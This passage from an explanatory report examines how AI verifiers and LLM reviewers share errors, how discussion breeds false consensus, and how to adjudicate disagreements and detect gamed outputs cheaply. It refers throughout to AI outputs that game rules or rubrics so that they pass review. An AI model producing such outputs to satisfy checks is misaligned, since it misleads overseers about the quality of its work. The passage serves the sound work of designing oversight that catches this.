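The published counts allow a rough test of whether the two rounds missed faults independently. Across 230 chances to catch a fault (46 faults in each of five runs), the tests written before seeing the code missed 17 and those written afterwards missed 37. Both rounds missed the same fault in the same run ten times, compared with about three expected if the misses were independent. Five of those ten were a single fault in the equipment-loan service, which both rounds missed in every run. The verifier could see its earlier tests when it wrote the later ones, which should have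 reduced the overlap, if anything.

Reading the specification first also helped the Claude verifier raise points that Sion and April had deliberately left open, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. It raised two of these points in at least three of five runs when it began without the code. When it had the code from the start, it never raised either, perhaps because the code already implemented one answer to each.

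Both rounds used the specification, and the verifier never had the hidden tests that defined the faults, so the experiment varied access to the code but not to the grading rules.

It also shows the danger of acting on every flag. If one failed test had been enough to stop a release, the two-round Claude verifier would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Fixing a defect in the software that ran the tests only reduced this to eight runs. Fewer than 1% of the verifier's tests were themselves wrong, but in a suite of 100 tests, an error rate of 0.7% per test gives about a 50% chance that at least one is wrong.

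### Recording verdicts separately

In academic peer review, reviewers normally judge a paper separately and can then discuss their judgments. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) imitated this process with up to eight language models from different families. The models assessed 1,404 papers that people had already reviewed for six machine learning conferences.

Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' did. But the eight models' combined scores were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Their combined reviews also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

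Shared errors limit a panel of reviewers much as they limit a long rubric in Shen and colleagues' analysis. If n equally accurate reviewers have errors with correlation ρ, averaging their scores reduces error as much as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent reviewers would. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 2.6. No number of extra reviewers could raise it above 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) finds a similar floor when a jury of models ranks 20 others, since more judges reduce the error only down to what the judges share.

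Discussion did not remove the shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

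The comparison treats human judgments as the standard, and people may have been wrong about some papers. The measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for problems that only the models found. Still, agreement that grows without accuracy is a poor reason for confidence, and it isn't limited to AI. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes a study of grant review in which discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between panels. In another study it describes, evaluators lowered their scores after seeing harsher ones from colleagues by more than they raised them after seeing kinder ones.

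Seeing a colleague's verdict early reduces the rule-blind reviewer's contribution most, because that contribution is to object where the rule-aware reviewer has passed the output. Suppose the rule-blind reviewer saw those passes first and dropped half of the objections that only it would have raised. In the independent case, the pair would then catch 51 gamed outputs instead of 72. The two reviewers would also disagree less often, which the designer might mistake for an improvement.

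Both reviewers should therefore save a verdict and their reasons before either sees the other's. They can exchange reasons afterwards if the system keeps the original versions.

### Who settles a disagreement

An adjudicator then has to decide which reviewer is right. One from the same model family as the reviewers may share their blind spots, and other models may too. Wei and colleagues tested nine models as adjudicators. Newsroom America reports that all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they had AI reviews and on 5.8% when they had the human reviews. Some of that difference was unavoidable, because the conferences had based their decisions on the human reviews.

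The best person to settle a disagreement depends on what it is about. A pharmacist is the right person to judge whether spacing the tablets removes the risk, and doesn't need the rubric to do so. Anyone who has the brief and the criterion can check whether the brief cites the right filing. If the reviewer who hasn't seen the rules merely dislikes the tone, only the user or the owner of the rules can say whether tone matters.

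An adjudicator should see the request, the output and each specific objection with the passage it concerns. Scores alone can hide what a reviewer noticed. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five wrong numbers in the text of research papers. More than nine in ten reviews by language models quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the scores hardly fell. Some of these reviews may have repeated a number without noticing that it was wrong. An adjudicator could tell this from the text of the review, but not from its score.

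The adjudicator shouldn't know at first which reviewer raised an objection, how many agreed or what score the grader gave. A system can present the objection as a question, such as "Does taking the tablets four hours apart remove the risk?" After the adjudicator answers, the system can show them the rules to check for a gap. If the objection is that the output missed a requirement, the adjudicator needs the relevant criterion from the start.

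Human reviewers also make mistakes. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tested an LLM judge by having people rule on the same checks without seeing the judge's rulings. Two people disagreed on about one check in ten. If their errors were independent, each would have been wrong about 5% of the time. If they shared some errors, the rate would be higher, because two people who make the same mistake agree.

### What it costs

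Suppose a person takes ten minutes to settle each disagreement in the worked example.

| | If catches are independent | If catches are contained |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements to settle | 220 | 196 |
| Hours of work | 37 | 33 |
| Gamed outputs found this way | 54 | 30 |
| Gamed outputs that both reviewers pass | 28 | 40 |

Reading all 1,000 outputs at the same speed would take 167 hours. Adjudication takes much less time, though an adjudicator who is wrong 5% of the time would also reject about eight sound outputs and let through two or three gamed ones. The second AI review is usually the smaller expense. In Sion and April's study, independent checking used 67,000 to 126,000 tokens per run, in addition to the builder's.

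A designer who adjudicates only disagreements never examines the faults that both reviewers miss. Checking a random sample of the outputs that both passed will reveal some of these faults, but it's a poor way to measure the overlap. A sample of 200 would contain about seven gamed outputs in the independent case and ten in the contained case, which is too small a difference to tell the cases apart.

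A more efficient test gives both reviewers 100 outputs that experts already know to be gamed. Together they would catch about 72 if their errors were independent, and 60 if one reviewer caught everything the other did. The test also shows which reviewer found each fault. If the rule-aware reviewer finds nothing that the rule-blind one missed, the designer can drop the rule-aware reviewer and save the six hours a person would need to check its 38 false alarms. The 100 outputs have to include some with missing requirements as well as some with false claims, or the test will favour the rule-blind reviewer.
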